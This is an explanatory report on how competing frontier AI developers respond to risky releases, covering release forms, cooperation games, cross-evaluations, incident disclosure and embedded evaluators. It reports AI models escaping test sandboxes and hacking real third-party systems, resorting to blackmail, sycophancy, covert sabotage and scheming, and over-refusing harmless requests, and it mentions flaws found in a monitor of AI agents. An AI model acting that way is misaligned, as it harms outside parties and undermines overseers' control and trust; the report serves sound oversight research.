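# How Competing AI Developers Respond to Risky Releases Without a Binding Agreement

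## Risky releases and the responses open to rival developers

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability available. They compete for the same customers and researchers, and they watch one another's releases closely. Occasionally one of them releases, or is about to release, a model that the others judge unsafe. The others have no binding common protocol for responding, so each company decides for itself what to do, sometimes by copying the first to respond.

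Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI system that matches or exceeds the most capable ones in use. That standard rises as models improve, but Rijo adds that lawmakers have tied the label to fixed amounts of computation, 10²⁵ operations in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California and New York. The main American developers are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI (GPT), Google (Gemini), Meta, and xAI (Grok), which merged with SpaceX in 2026. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek compete with them. Google also owns about 13.7% of its rival Anthropic, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's 5 Biggest Rivals*. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta together released 44 major models in 2026 up to 18 November, or about one a week, according to Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026).

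### Forms of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the ways of releasing a model into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Four levels are enough to understand how rivals react.

Internal use, in which only the developer's own staff and systems run the model, is not strictly a release, but it can still harm outsiders. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests before release, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection live. One of them, an internal research model, attacked third parties' systems, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

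In a restricted release, the developer gives the model only to selected users, or blocks some of its capabilities, before or instead of general release. Anthropic did both in November 2026 with one underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents Fable as the version for all users, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Mythos as the version for organisations that apply and pass verification. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that when Fable's filters block a request, a different Claude model answers it. Enterprise customers outside the verification programme can also use Mythos inside a code-scanning product. Restriction is often a first step towards general release. Anthropic had at first let only a handful of organisations use a Mythos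 model because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient, but it released a public version less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

General access lets anyone sign up and use the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. The model itself stays on computers that the developer controls. The researcher Toby Shevlane calls this kind of access "structured access". *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that a developer that controls the interface can enforce its rules, monitor what users do and revoke their access.

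The remaining form of release is open weights. The developer publishes the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training produces, so anyone can run and modify the model on their own machines.

Of these four, only open weights cannot be recalled. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) notes that a developer can, at least in theory, reduce, restrict or block access to a closed model when people misuse it, but cannot do so with open weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but motivated people can still get copies elsewhere. A developer also cannot make anyone install a repaired version, and users can remove the safeguards through further training.

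Withdrawing a closed model prevents further use but does not reverse the effects of earlier use. An attacker who has already used it to break into a network keeps whatever they took. A competitor may also have trained another model on its outputs, a practice known as distillation, which Help Net Security lists among Anthropic's current worries.

### What makes a release risky

A release is risky when the model's dangerous capabilities or behaviour may exceed the safeguards around it. The same model might therefore be risky to release with open weights but acceptable to release behind identity checks.

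The most obvious danger is misuse. An October 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how the model GLM 5.3 took Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users and turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 to produce, and such work used to require a specialist.

A model can also act outside its instructions without a malicious user. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping it. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. That is a large improvement, but the newer model also said more often that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic concedes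 makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Such behaviour has already affected systems outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Other harms are ordinary and grow with the number of users. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* cites early findings that dependence on AI tools weakens critical thinking and encourages people to trust a system's answers without checking them. These effects may be trivial for one person, but Bengio and colleagues put weekly users of the leading systems at 700 million or more in early 2026. At that scale, a fault that seriously misled one in 100,000 weekly users would affect at least 7,000 people a week.

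Developers can agree on all these dangers and still disagree about a particular launch because they measure its risk against different baselines. Marginal risk is the extent to which a release increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. By that measure, the first model with a new dangerous ability looks much worse than the second, which looks nearly harmless because the ability is already available. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increments, each acceptable alone, can compound into a substantial total. Some developers have written marginal-risk reasoning into their safety policies, in competitor clauses that let them change their safeguards after a rival's release.

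### An invented case: developers A, B, C and D

Suppose developer A releases a model with strong hacking ability. Anyone can use it through an API, and its filters against misuse are weak. Developer B has finished a model of about the same ability but hasn't released it. Developer C is some months behind, and developer D is further behind and normally publishes its models' weights. B, C and D all think A has made a mistake, and each must decide how to respond.

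Unilateral action is a step that one developer takes regardless of what the others do. B might delay its model for ten weeks to build better filters, and keep to that delay even if C and D launched the next morning.

Suppose C reads about B's delay, concludes that customers will soon expect such filters, and builds them too. D sees what both did and keeps its weights private this time. This is parallel unilateral action, in which several developers take similar steps without an agreement, each deciding separately after seeing what the others did. None of them has promised anything, and any of them can change course within a day.

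Developers act jointly when they plan or agree on steps together. If B, C and D agree on a call that none of them will offer exploit-writing to unverified users until its model has passed a shared test, they are acting jointly, even if a company that breaks the agreement faces no penalty. A binding protocol is a common rule that someone can enforce against a developer that breaks it, such as a regulator with the power to fine. Such a rule could also apply to A, which wasn't on the call and didn't want to be.

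An outsider who saw only the filters could not tell whether developers had acted in parallel or jointly. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (August 2026), Siegler compared an apparent lull among the leading laboratories to the yellow flag in motor racing, which requires drivers to slow down and forbids overtaking. He granted that the analogy was imperfect, mainly because the laboratories had no formal agreement. Without a binding rule like the yellow flag, the lull he described was at most parallel restraint.

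California's Senate Bill 53, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Each developer writes its own framework, so the law binds each company separately, and their standards may differ.

### What B, C and D can do

The three have eight broad responses, and they can combine them. B could tighten its filters and still bring its launch forward.

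| Response | What it could mean in the case | Does it need another frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up | C shortens its testing to launch sooner | No |
| Loosen safeguards | B drops filters that A's model does not have | No |
| Tighten safeguards | B blocks requests to write exploits | No |
| Restrict its own release | B admits only verified security teams | No |
| Warn or criticise | C publishes what it found when it tested A's model | No |
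| Build defences | B uses its model to find flaws before attackers do | No, but software makers must take part |
| Slow development | D postpones its next training run | No, though the effect depends on rivals |
| Negotiate | B proposes a shared test or a pause | Yes |

Of the possible responses to a risky release, only negotiation strictly requires another frontier developer. Even slowing development, the response people most readily assume must be collective, is something a company can do alone, and some have put conditions for doing so in their frontier safety policies. These are a developer's published rules on which capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these policies in December 2025 and found that nine set out conditions for halting plans to deploy a model and eight for halting its development. A written condition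 is weaker evidence than an actual halt that a company will slow down alone.

A developer can work with other companies to build defences without needing rival laboratories to agree. When Anthropic introduced Mythos in April 2026, it shared the model with selected companies, including Apple and Nvidia, so that they could harden their own software against AI-assisted attacks, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. In the invented case, B could do the same the day after A's launch, and it would help even if A changed nothing.

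Developers can also carry out several of the responses jointly. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways laboratories could work together: testing one another's models, telling each other about incidents and near misses, sharing safety methods, pooling computing power for safety work, setting technical standards, and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a safety threshold. B can test its own model alone, but it cannot learn about C's near misses unless C reports them, and a pause that covers both companies requires both to agree.

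### Who bears the cost of holding back

If B waits ten weeks, it loses sales to A during that time and may lose some customers permanently. If the delay prevents some break-ins, everyone with a network benefits, including hospitals, banks, C, D and A itself. B bears the whole cost but receives only a small share of the benefit. C and D can see this before they decide, so each may launch early even if it sincerely prefers that everyone wait.

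*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, is an early statement of this problem for AI. It describes a race to the bottom on safety. One company cuts its safety spending to move faster, which lowers the others' expected place in the race and gives them a reason to cut theirs. The companies end up roughly where they would have been anyway, but with riskier products. In the paper's terms, a company "cooperates" if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development and "defects" if it does not. Cooperating companies still compete over everything else.

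They set this out as a game between two companies. Let *a* be what a company expects if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects while the other cooperates, and *d* if both defect, and let *p* be the probability it assigns to the other cooperating. Cooperation is then the rational choice when

*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that favour cooperation: high trust (a larger *p*), shared upside (a larger *a*), low exposure (a smaller loss at *b*), low advantage (a smaller *c*) and shared downside (a smaller *d*).

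A hypothetical example shows how trust and payoffs interact. Suppose B's payoffs are *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 4 and *d* = 1. Cooperating is worth 3*p* to B and defecting is worth 3*p* + 1, so B should defect however much it trusts C. If the prospect of lawsuits over hacked networks lowers *c* from 4 to 2, defecting is worth *p* + 1, and B does better by cooperating whenever it thinks C is more likely than not to cooperate. B's trust in C affects its choice only in the second case, so appeals for companies to trust each other may achieve little until something else has changed the payoffs.

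Askell and colleagues thought that the problem would be worse when the frontrunners are close, because a small lead gained by defecting is then worth more. The frontrunners are close in late 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) shows Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all launching new flagship models within ten days. Google's stake in Anthropic slightly weakens Google's incentive to defect, since it recovers part of whatever it loses to Anthropic, but this probably has little effect on when it launches a model.

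"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" (2019) assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first, though in many industries latecomers do as well or better. It also models competition as a game played once. Real developers meet again with every release and can reward or punish what a rival did last time, which makes cooperation easier, so by the paper's own account the simple model errs towards pessimism. The paper also discusses why drug companies, which gain a great deal from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom in the same way. The most plausible explanation it offers is that regulation, liability and market pressure make these companies bear more of the consequences of the harm their products do. AI developers faced much weaker pressure of that kind in 2019.

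Another of their caveats is that the game assumes each company understands perfectly what the other is doing. In practice a company may underinvest in safety without realising it, and its rivals may be unable to tell whether it is keeping to an agreement or even to its own published policy. B's estimate of *p* is therefore limited by what it knows about C.

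## What developers learn about each other's models

A frontier developer can buy access to a rival's model on launch day, examine it, and read whatever the rival publishes with it. Two developers can also test each other's models or exchange warnings in confidence, an accident can force a disclosure, and outside evaluators can work on a developer's premises. These other channels usually reveal more about a model, but companies restrict them more tightly, so a competitor may learn less from an evaluator working at its rival than from its own paid account.

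### Buying access and reading the documents

A developer with an ordinary account can test how readily a competitor's model helps with a harmful request, and can compare models on a large scale. In one comparison described by Anthropic, participants in its fellowship programme worked with researchers at Thinking Machines Lab to generate more than 300,000 scenarios that forced models to choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them.

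But an account only lets C test A's model together with its safeguards. If the model refuses to write an exploit, C cannot tell whether A trained it to refuse or put a separate filter in front of it. This matters if somebody later finds a way around the filter. C may not get an account at all if A restricts the release to selected users. C also learns nothing this way about models that A has not released, so its knowledge is always out of date by the deployment lag, the time between a developer having a capability internally and outsiders being able to see it.

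Developers learn about each other's models partly from system cards. A developer usually publishes a system card with a new model, describing the model and the results of its own safety tests. Anthropic also issues periodic risk reports on its models. In both kinds of document, the developer decides what to measure and what to publish.

In 2026 METR, an outside nonprofit evaluator, had a rare chance to compare such documents with the evidence behind them. Anthropic had estimated in its Haiku 5.5 system card that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. After seeing internal data, METR put the figure at 1.9. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet launched, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explained. METR also read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one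 "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

This gap could have appeared even if everything Anthropic wrote was true, because the newest evidence came from models that no outsider had used. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the same point in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors). He wrote that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump.

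Corrections to these documents can also take months. In May, METR (2026) published a review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report and an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. By then, a rival using the February text would have been relying for about three months on a version that Anthropic was going to revise.

Mowshowitz has a more basic doubt about risk reports. He wrote on thezvi that he did not know how to specify one that xAI, Meta or, for that matter, Anthropic could not game if they chose to. As evidence, he noted that Anthropic had written one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept a different one as its real policy. He thinks the reports are useful when the company writing them respects the spirit of the exercise. Competitors have no easy way to check whether it does.

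### The cross-evaluation of August 2025

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to run their in-house safety tests on each other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's results. Anthropic tested two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which worked through a problem in text before answering. It ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. OpenAI tested the two Claude models and compared them with the same four OpenAI models.

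Both teams used the public API, but under the agreement each company relaxed some of the safety filters outside its model so the other could see how the model itself behaved. The companies also exchanged results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings.

The most laborious part of Anthropic's work used an auditing agent, a version of Claude that played the user and invented unusual situations over long conversations. Claude Opus 4 then scored the transcripts, usually without being told which model it was judging. The misuse scores were averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Bowman and colleagues warned that the absolute scores meant little because they depended on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts. They thought, however, that clear differences between models generally reflected real differences in behaviour.

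The largest concern was misuse. When background instructions encouraged compliance, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with planning terrorist attacks, making bombs and synthesising methamphetamine, and a simple direct request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more. o3 performed best among OpenAI's models and often matched or beat Anthropic's, although it wrongly refused harmless requests in about 4% of the transcripts, compared with under 1% for Sonnet 4. The opening summary of Anthropic's report groups o4-mini with o3 as a good performer, but the detailed results place it with the weaker models on misuse.

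All six models showed some sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, and all sometimes endorsed what looked like delusions, especially Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. Bowman and colleagues judged that every model except o3 struggled with the problem. In a fictional scenario designed to elicit blackmail, o3 resorted to it in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%.

OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were very good at protecting a password when their hidden instructions told them to, but did worse than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's trained refusals. On difficult factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, which avoided some errors but made them less useful. In tests for scheming, Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of bad behaviour, while Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than off.

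Neither company knew the other's models well, and this affected the results. Anthropic's tools gave the OpenAI models instructions for using software as plain text instead of through the mechanism OpenAI provides, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of transcripts. The Claude models succeeded more often at covert sabotage, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of that difference to their own test setup, which did not preserve the reasoning models' hidden text from one turn to the next. A developer that tests a competitor's model with nobody to correct it could easily mistake a fault in its own setup for a danger in the model, or the reverse.

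The exercise covered only models that were already on sale. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, after the testing but before the findings were published, so they described a generation of models it had already begun to replace. The findings were useful for improving safety tests but did little to help a company judge whether its rival's next launch would be dangerous. Testing unreleased models would solve that problem but would give a competitor an early look at the product.

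Bowman and colleagues expected closely coordinated work like the 2025 exercise with OpenAI to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because it takes a lot of organising. They thought publishing the tests would scale better, since other developers could then run them as they saw fit. OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run but wanted more standardised tools, which it thought government institutes could help with. If companies do publish their tests, each could achieve much of what the 2025 exercise did by testing its rivals' models independently, although the rivals' filters would still be in place.

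### Warnings exchanged in confidence

A developer that discovers a new way around its own safeguards may want to warn its competitors, because the same method could work on their models, but it will not want to make the method public. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provides a private channel for such warnings. In March 2025 its member companies signed a voluntary agreement to share safety-relevant information, and the Forum piloted the sharing among Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. That group does not include xAI or any Chinese developer.

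The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (12 May 2026) lists vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern" as information that members may share with one another. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses such as jailbreaks and ways of corrupting training data. Threat information covers who is trying to get unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, and how. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for instance in biological weapons, hacking or autonomous action.

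The category of shared information that matters most before a risky release is capabilities of concern. For example, developer A could tell the others before launch that its model writes working exploits. But the agreement is voluntary, and the Forum describes no duty to send such a warning before a release or by any deadline. The agreement also limits recipients to nine uses of the information, all for safety and security, such as improving their safeguards, tests and monitoring. Deciding when to launch their own models is not one of the nine, although it might fall under a permitted use, informing internal safety policies.

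Outsiders cannot see what members share through this channel. The Forum reports that the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements at member companies, but the brief gives no example. Members might be exchanging frank warnings about their own unreleased models, or mostly passing on news about attackers.

Much of the brief distinguishes this kind of sharing from incident reporting and incident response. Sharing is continuous and flows in several directions, usually before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting is formal notice to an authority, generally required by a law or an order, after an event that meets a set definition. Incident response is the work of containing an unfolding incident and recovering from it, done mainly by the affected developer's own staff. A regulator can receive prompt reports but have nobody able to act on them.

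The Forum particularly warns against rules that would require companies to report information to government once they share it with other companies, because companies would then share less. It would prefer that near misses and other early signals be shared mostly through voluntary channels. The concern about incentives is reasonable, but this arrangement also suits the Forum's members, since the public and perhaps regulators would be unable to read many of the earliest warnings.

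In 2026, developers also shared information about distillation, the unauthorised copying of a model through its outputs. Their commercial interests coincide here, because any company with a valuable closed model loses when somebody copies it. If B recognises a copier's accounts, it loses almost nothing by warning C, and C has good reason to return the favour. Copying is also a safety problem, since the copy may lack the original's safeguards, but the companies would want to stop it even if it were safe.

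B would find it much harder to send a warning about a capability of concern, because it would have to tell its competitors how far its unreleased model had advanced. That might prompt them to hurry, and would give them grounds to criticise the launch. Askell and colleagues' analysis of cooperation also suggests that companies share the benefit of acting against copiers and gain little by holding back, whereas a company that keeps quiet about its own model protects its lead. Cooperation against copying is therefore weak evidence that developers would tell each other about dangers in their own models.

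### How disclosure spread after July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the break-in that month, so competitors learned something about a model they could not yet buy. According to Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026), the intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not detect it until it was over and the FBI knew about it.

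Anthropic responded by working with Irregular, an outside company that runs cybersecurity tests, to review more than 141,000 of its own evaluation runs for similar cases. On 30 July it announced that it had found three break-ins, the earliest from April, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Claude had used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and two of the three victims had not noticed. Anthropic has since reported a fourth case, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

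Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August. One of its models had got onto the internet during a test and exploited a weakness in another company's service. Meta learned of this from Irregular, which ran the test. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) quotes an Irregular spokesperson calling it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. The timing suggests, though it does not prove, that Anthropic's search led Irregular to Meta's case. If so, the warning reached Meta through a contractor that both companies happened to use, and a developer with a different contractor might have heard nothing.

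OpenAI's disclosure probably made the next two, from Anthropic and Meta, somewhat easier. Meta could describe its case as similar to incidents that other companies had already reported, which OpenAI could not do because it went first. Pardesi and Dey also report that a group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the breach, but mention no such request to Anthropic or Meta.

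But the three cases were not equally serious, and that alone could explain why OpenAI had a rougher reception. Its agent had used a previously unknown vulnerability to get out, while configuration errors had left the connection open for the other two companies' models. Staying silent was also riskier by August, because Irregular knew the cause and journalists were asking about similar cases. OpenAI and Anthropic also had their own reasons to disclose bad news early, since both were preparing to sell shares to the public. TRT Haber's *Meta’ya ait yapay zeka internete bağlanarak bir şirketi hackledi* notes that some commentators questioned the timing of the announcements because of these planned sales.

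The first disclosure most clearly affected what other companies looked for. Anthropic's earliest incident went unreported for about three months because the company found it only after events at OpenAI prompted a review of old test runs. Making disclosure easier does not help with incidents that companies have not found.

In their announcements, Anthropic did not name the victims, and Meta did not name the model or say when the incident took place. The Information identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. The leaders of six companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September. Of them, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents of this kind by the end of the month. Google and xAI also signed, but outsiders cannot tell whether they searched their records and found nothing or never searched.

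### Evaluators inside the company

Under the White House accord, each company is to have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether its safety controls work. Anthropic had already proposed closer scrutiny than an ordinary audit, using embedded evaluators. These are outside assessors with continuing access inside a developer, similar to an employee's. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made them the first step of the plan in his September essay on slowing AI progress, and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence".

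Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the private talks, who said that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

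The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have the developer's staff watch the evaluators at work. Another was to bar evaluators from being embedded at two developers at the same time. This ban would make leaks less likely, but it would also reduce the already small number of people who can compare two developers from the inside.

Anthropic published its terms on 15 October in a post titled *An update on independent evaluators*. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company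 practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. METR is in the top tier, and other evaluators get less access. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report, is in that tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.

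OpenAI had not yet presented a plan of its own when Anthropic published these terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. But OpenAI had let outsiders in for a shorter, in-depth review of a single system. METR's *Updates*, a list of the organisation's work, describes how one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents for misbehaviour. They found several new vulnerabilities, and METR published an account on 22 October. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic in March, with a similar result.

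METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows that an outsider with deep access can see a great deal, though little of it may reach anyone else. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish pointed out that the work began before the embedding scheme and was separate from it. From 12 August to 29 October, METR interviewed staff and studied data on training, computing power and the performance of unreleased models. These models included three that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR published its report on 5 November, a week after its access ended. By comparison, Anthropic's first break-in was announced about three months after it happened.

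The public learned the report's main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information, which removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The redactions included an analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow further progress, according to thezvi. METR accepted that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal, as Infobae reported.

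McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced. He admitted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR.

That is a serious argument, and it applies most strongly to competing developers. A competitor needs evidence about the cause of the acceleration to judge how worried to be, but the same evidence would help it catch up. A competitor that sees only the headline learns that Anthropic is moving quickly, but very little about how to respond safely. Some may conclude that they should hurry too.

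Critics of the embedding scheme mainly object that it falls short of the original promise. Mowshowitz welcomed Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments, but complained on thezvi that the companies were not providing the full employee-like access they had offered, because even a well-meaning developer has intellectual property to hide. Excluding customer data and legal advice is a weak ground for complaint, since a company might keep those from many of its own staff. Withholding the architecture is a more substantial limit. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because the same evaluators may work for other companies, although the company says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

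The size of the team may matter more than the exclusions. Anthropic compared its scheme to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that banks get teams of examiners with decades of established practice, and that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. He argued that they would spend most of their time keeping up with the internal documents and would leave some things unreviewed. He still preferred the scheme to having none.

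The evaluators' independence is also a concern because Anthropic and OpenAI choose them. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, but acknowledges that they have given it access and tokens, in effect free use of their models, for its evaluations and research. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, seems to be in a more awkward position. Anthropic chose it as an evaluator and says evaluators should not depend on Anthropic financially, yet Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least a billion dollars to jointly developing new safeguards.

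Embedded evaluators cannot freely share what they find with competing developers. METR (2026) sorts information from the companies it works with into six confidentiality levels, the strictest of which limits access to a closed group within the organisation. Under the Anthropic arrangement, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team sees. METR could therefore know that two competing developers' models had the same dangerous flaw and be unable to tell either developer about the other.

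A joint assessment avoids part of this problem. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies shared models and non-public information, and METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, independent of public releases, so it can cover a model that no competitor has been able to test.

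## When restraint pays without an agreement

A developer that knows a good deal about its rivals' models must still decide whether to hold back when nobody has promised to do the same. In Askell and colleagues' 2019 game, each company makes that decision only once. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study a more realistic case, in which two companies watch each other and can speed up or slow down at any moment. They find that companies that care only about profit can sustain a safe pace without government intervention if the danger is large enough compared with the extra profit from going faster, and if neither company can build a big lead in secret.

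### The game

At every moment, each company chooses a development speed between 0 and 1. Speed 1 is racing and speed 0 is a pause, which the company can end at any time. A company's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so one unit of time at full speed adds one unit of capability.

Meanwhile, a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate *g*, also between 0 and 1. The threshold represents the state of safety research, or how well institutions have prepared, and the companies cannot change it. The danger depends only on the more advanced company's capability. There is no danger while that capability is at or below the threshold. Once it exceeds the threshold, a disaster can strike at any moment and would permanently end both companies' profits. The rate at which disaster strikes is the hazard, λ, so a hazard of 0.03 means roughly a 3% chance of disaster per unit of time. If the company then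 pauses, the hazard continues until the threshold catches up.

A company's profit at any moment is exp(α*A* − β*A*′), where *A* is its own capability and *A*′ is its rival's. Each unit of its own progress raises its profit by a fraction of about α, and each unit of its rival's progress lowers it by a fraction of about β. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both companies earn more when they advance together. The companies discount future profits at a rate *r*.

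Pacing generally means advancing more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up. In the game, it means specifically that the leader moves at speed *g*, along the threshold, and never creates any danger.

### Three regions

Suppose developers B and C are level with each other and exactly at the threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at the rate *g*(α − β) and they never face a disaster. For each unit of current profit, the whole future is worth

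*P* = 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))

If both race forever, profits grow at the higher rate α − β, but a disaster could end them at any time. A constant hazard reduces the value of the future just as a higher discount rate would, so racing is worth

*R* = 1 / (*r* − α + β + λ)

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when the denominator of *P* is no larger than the denominator of *R*:

*r* − *g*(α − β) ≤ *r* − (α − β) + λ

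The discount rate cancels, which leaves

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth that B and C get by racing together instead of pacing. If the hazard is smaller than that, pacing cannot last, because either company can secure at least *R* by racing, whatever the other does. (When the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same.)

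If *r* = 0.10, α = 0.10, β = 0.06 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoff is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02. Pacing is then worth 1/0.08, or 12.5 times current profit, and racing is worth 1/(0.06 + λ) times current profit, where λ is the hazard. At a hazard of 0.01, racing is worth 14.3 times current profit, so both companies prefer it. At 0.03, it is worth 11.1 times current profit, so both prefer pacing. These values are only illustrative. Fudenberg and Koh do not estimate any of them for real companies, and they plot their own graphs with quite different values.

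At a low hazard of 0.019, B and C would both rather race, even though that hazard amounts to about a 17% chance of disaster within a decade if a unit of time is a year. A binding contract between them wouldn't help, since neither would want to sign it. In the game, the companies weigh only their own lost profits. As Fudenberg and Koh note, companies that also cared about the losses to everyone else would pace more readily. So the public could want restraint at many hazards where the companies don't.

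A second cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, applies to a company whose rival will race whatever happens. If the company is ahead and slows from full speed to *g*, it gives up (1 − *g*)α in profit growth but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. The rival's progress hurts it as much as before. Slowing temporarily therefore pays only if λ is above this cutoff, which is 0.05 in the example.

The two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions. An equilibrium here is a pair of plans in which neither company can do better by changing only its own plan.

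- **Racing only (λ below 0.02).** Racing in every situation is an equilibrium, and level companies at the threshold cannot keep pacing forever.
- **Racing and pacing (λ from 0.02 to 0.05).** Both are equilibria.
- **Pacing only (λ above 0.05).** Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing in every situation is not. Fudenberg and Koh do not show that every other reckless plan fails too.

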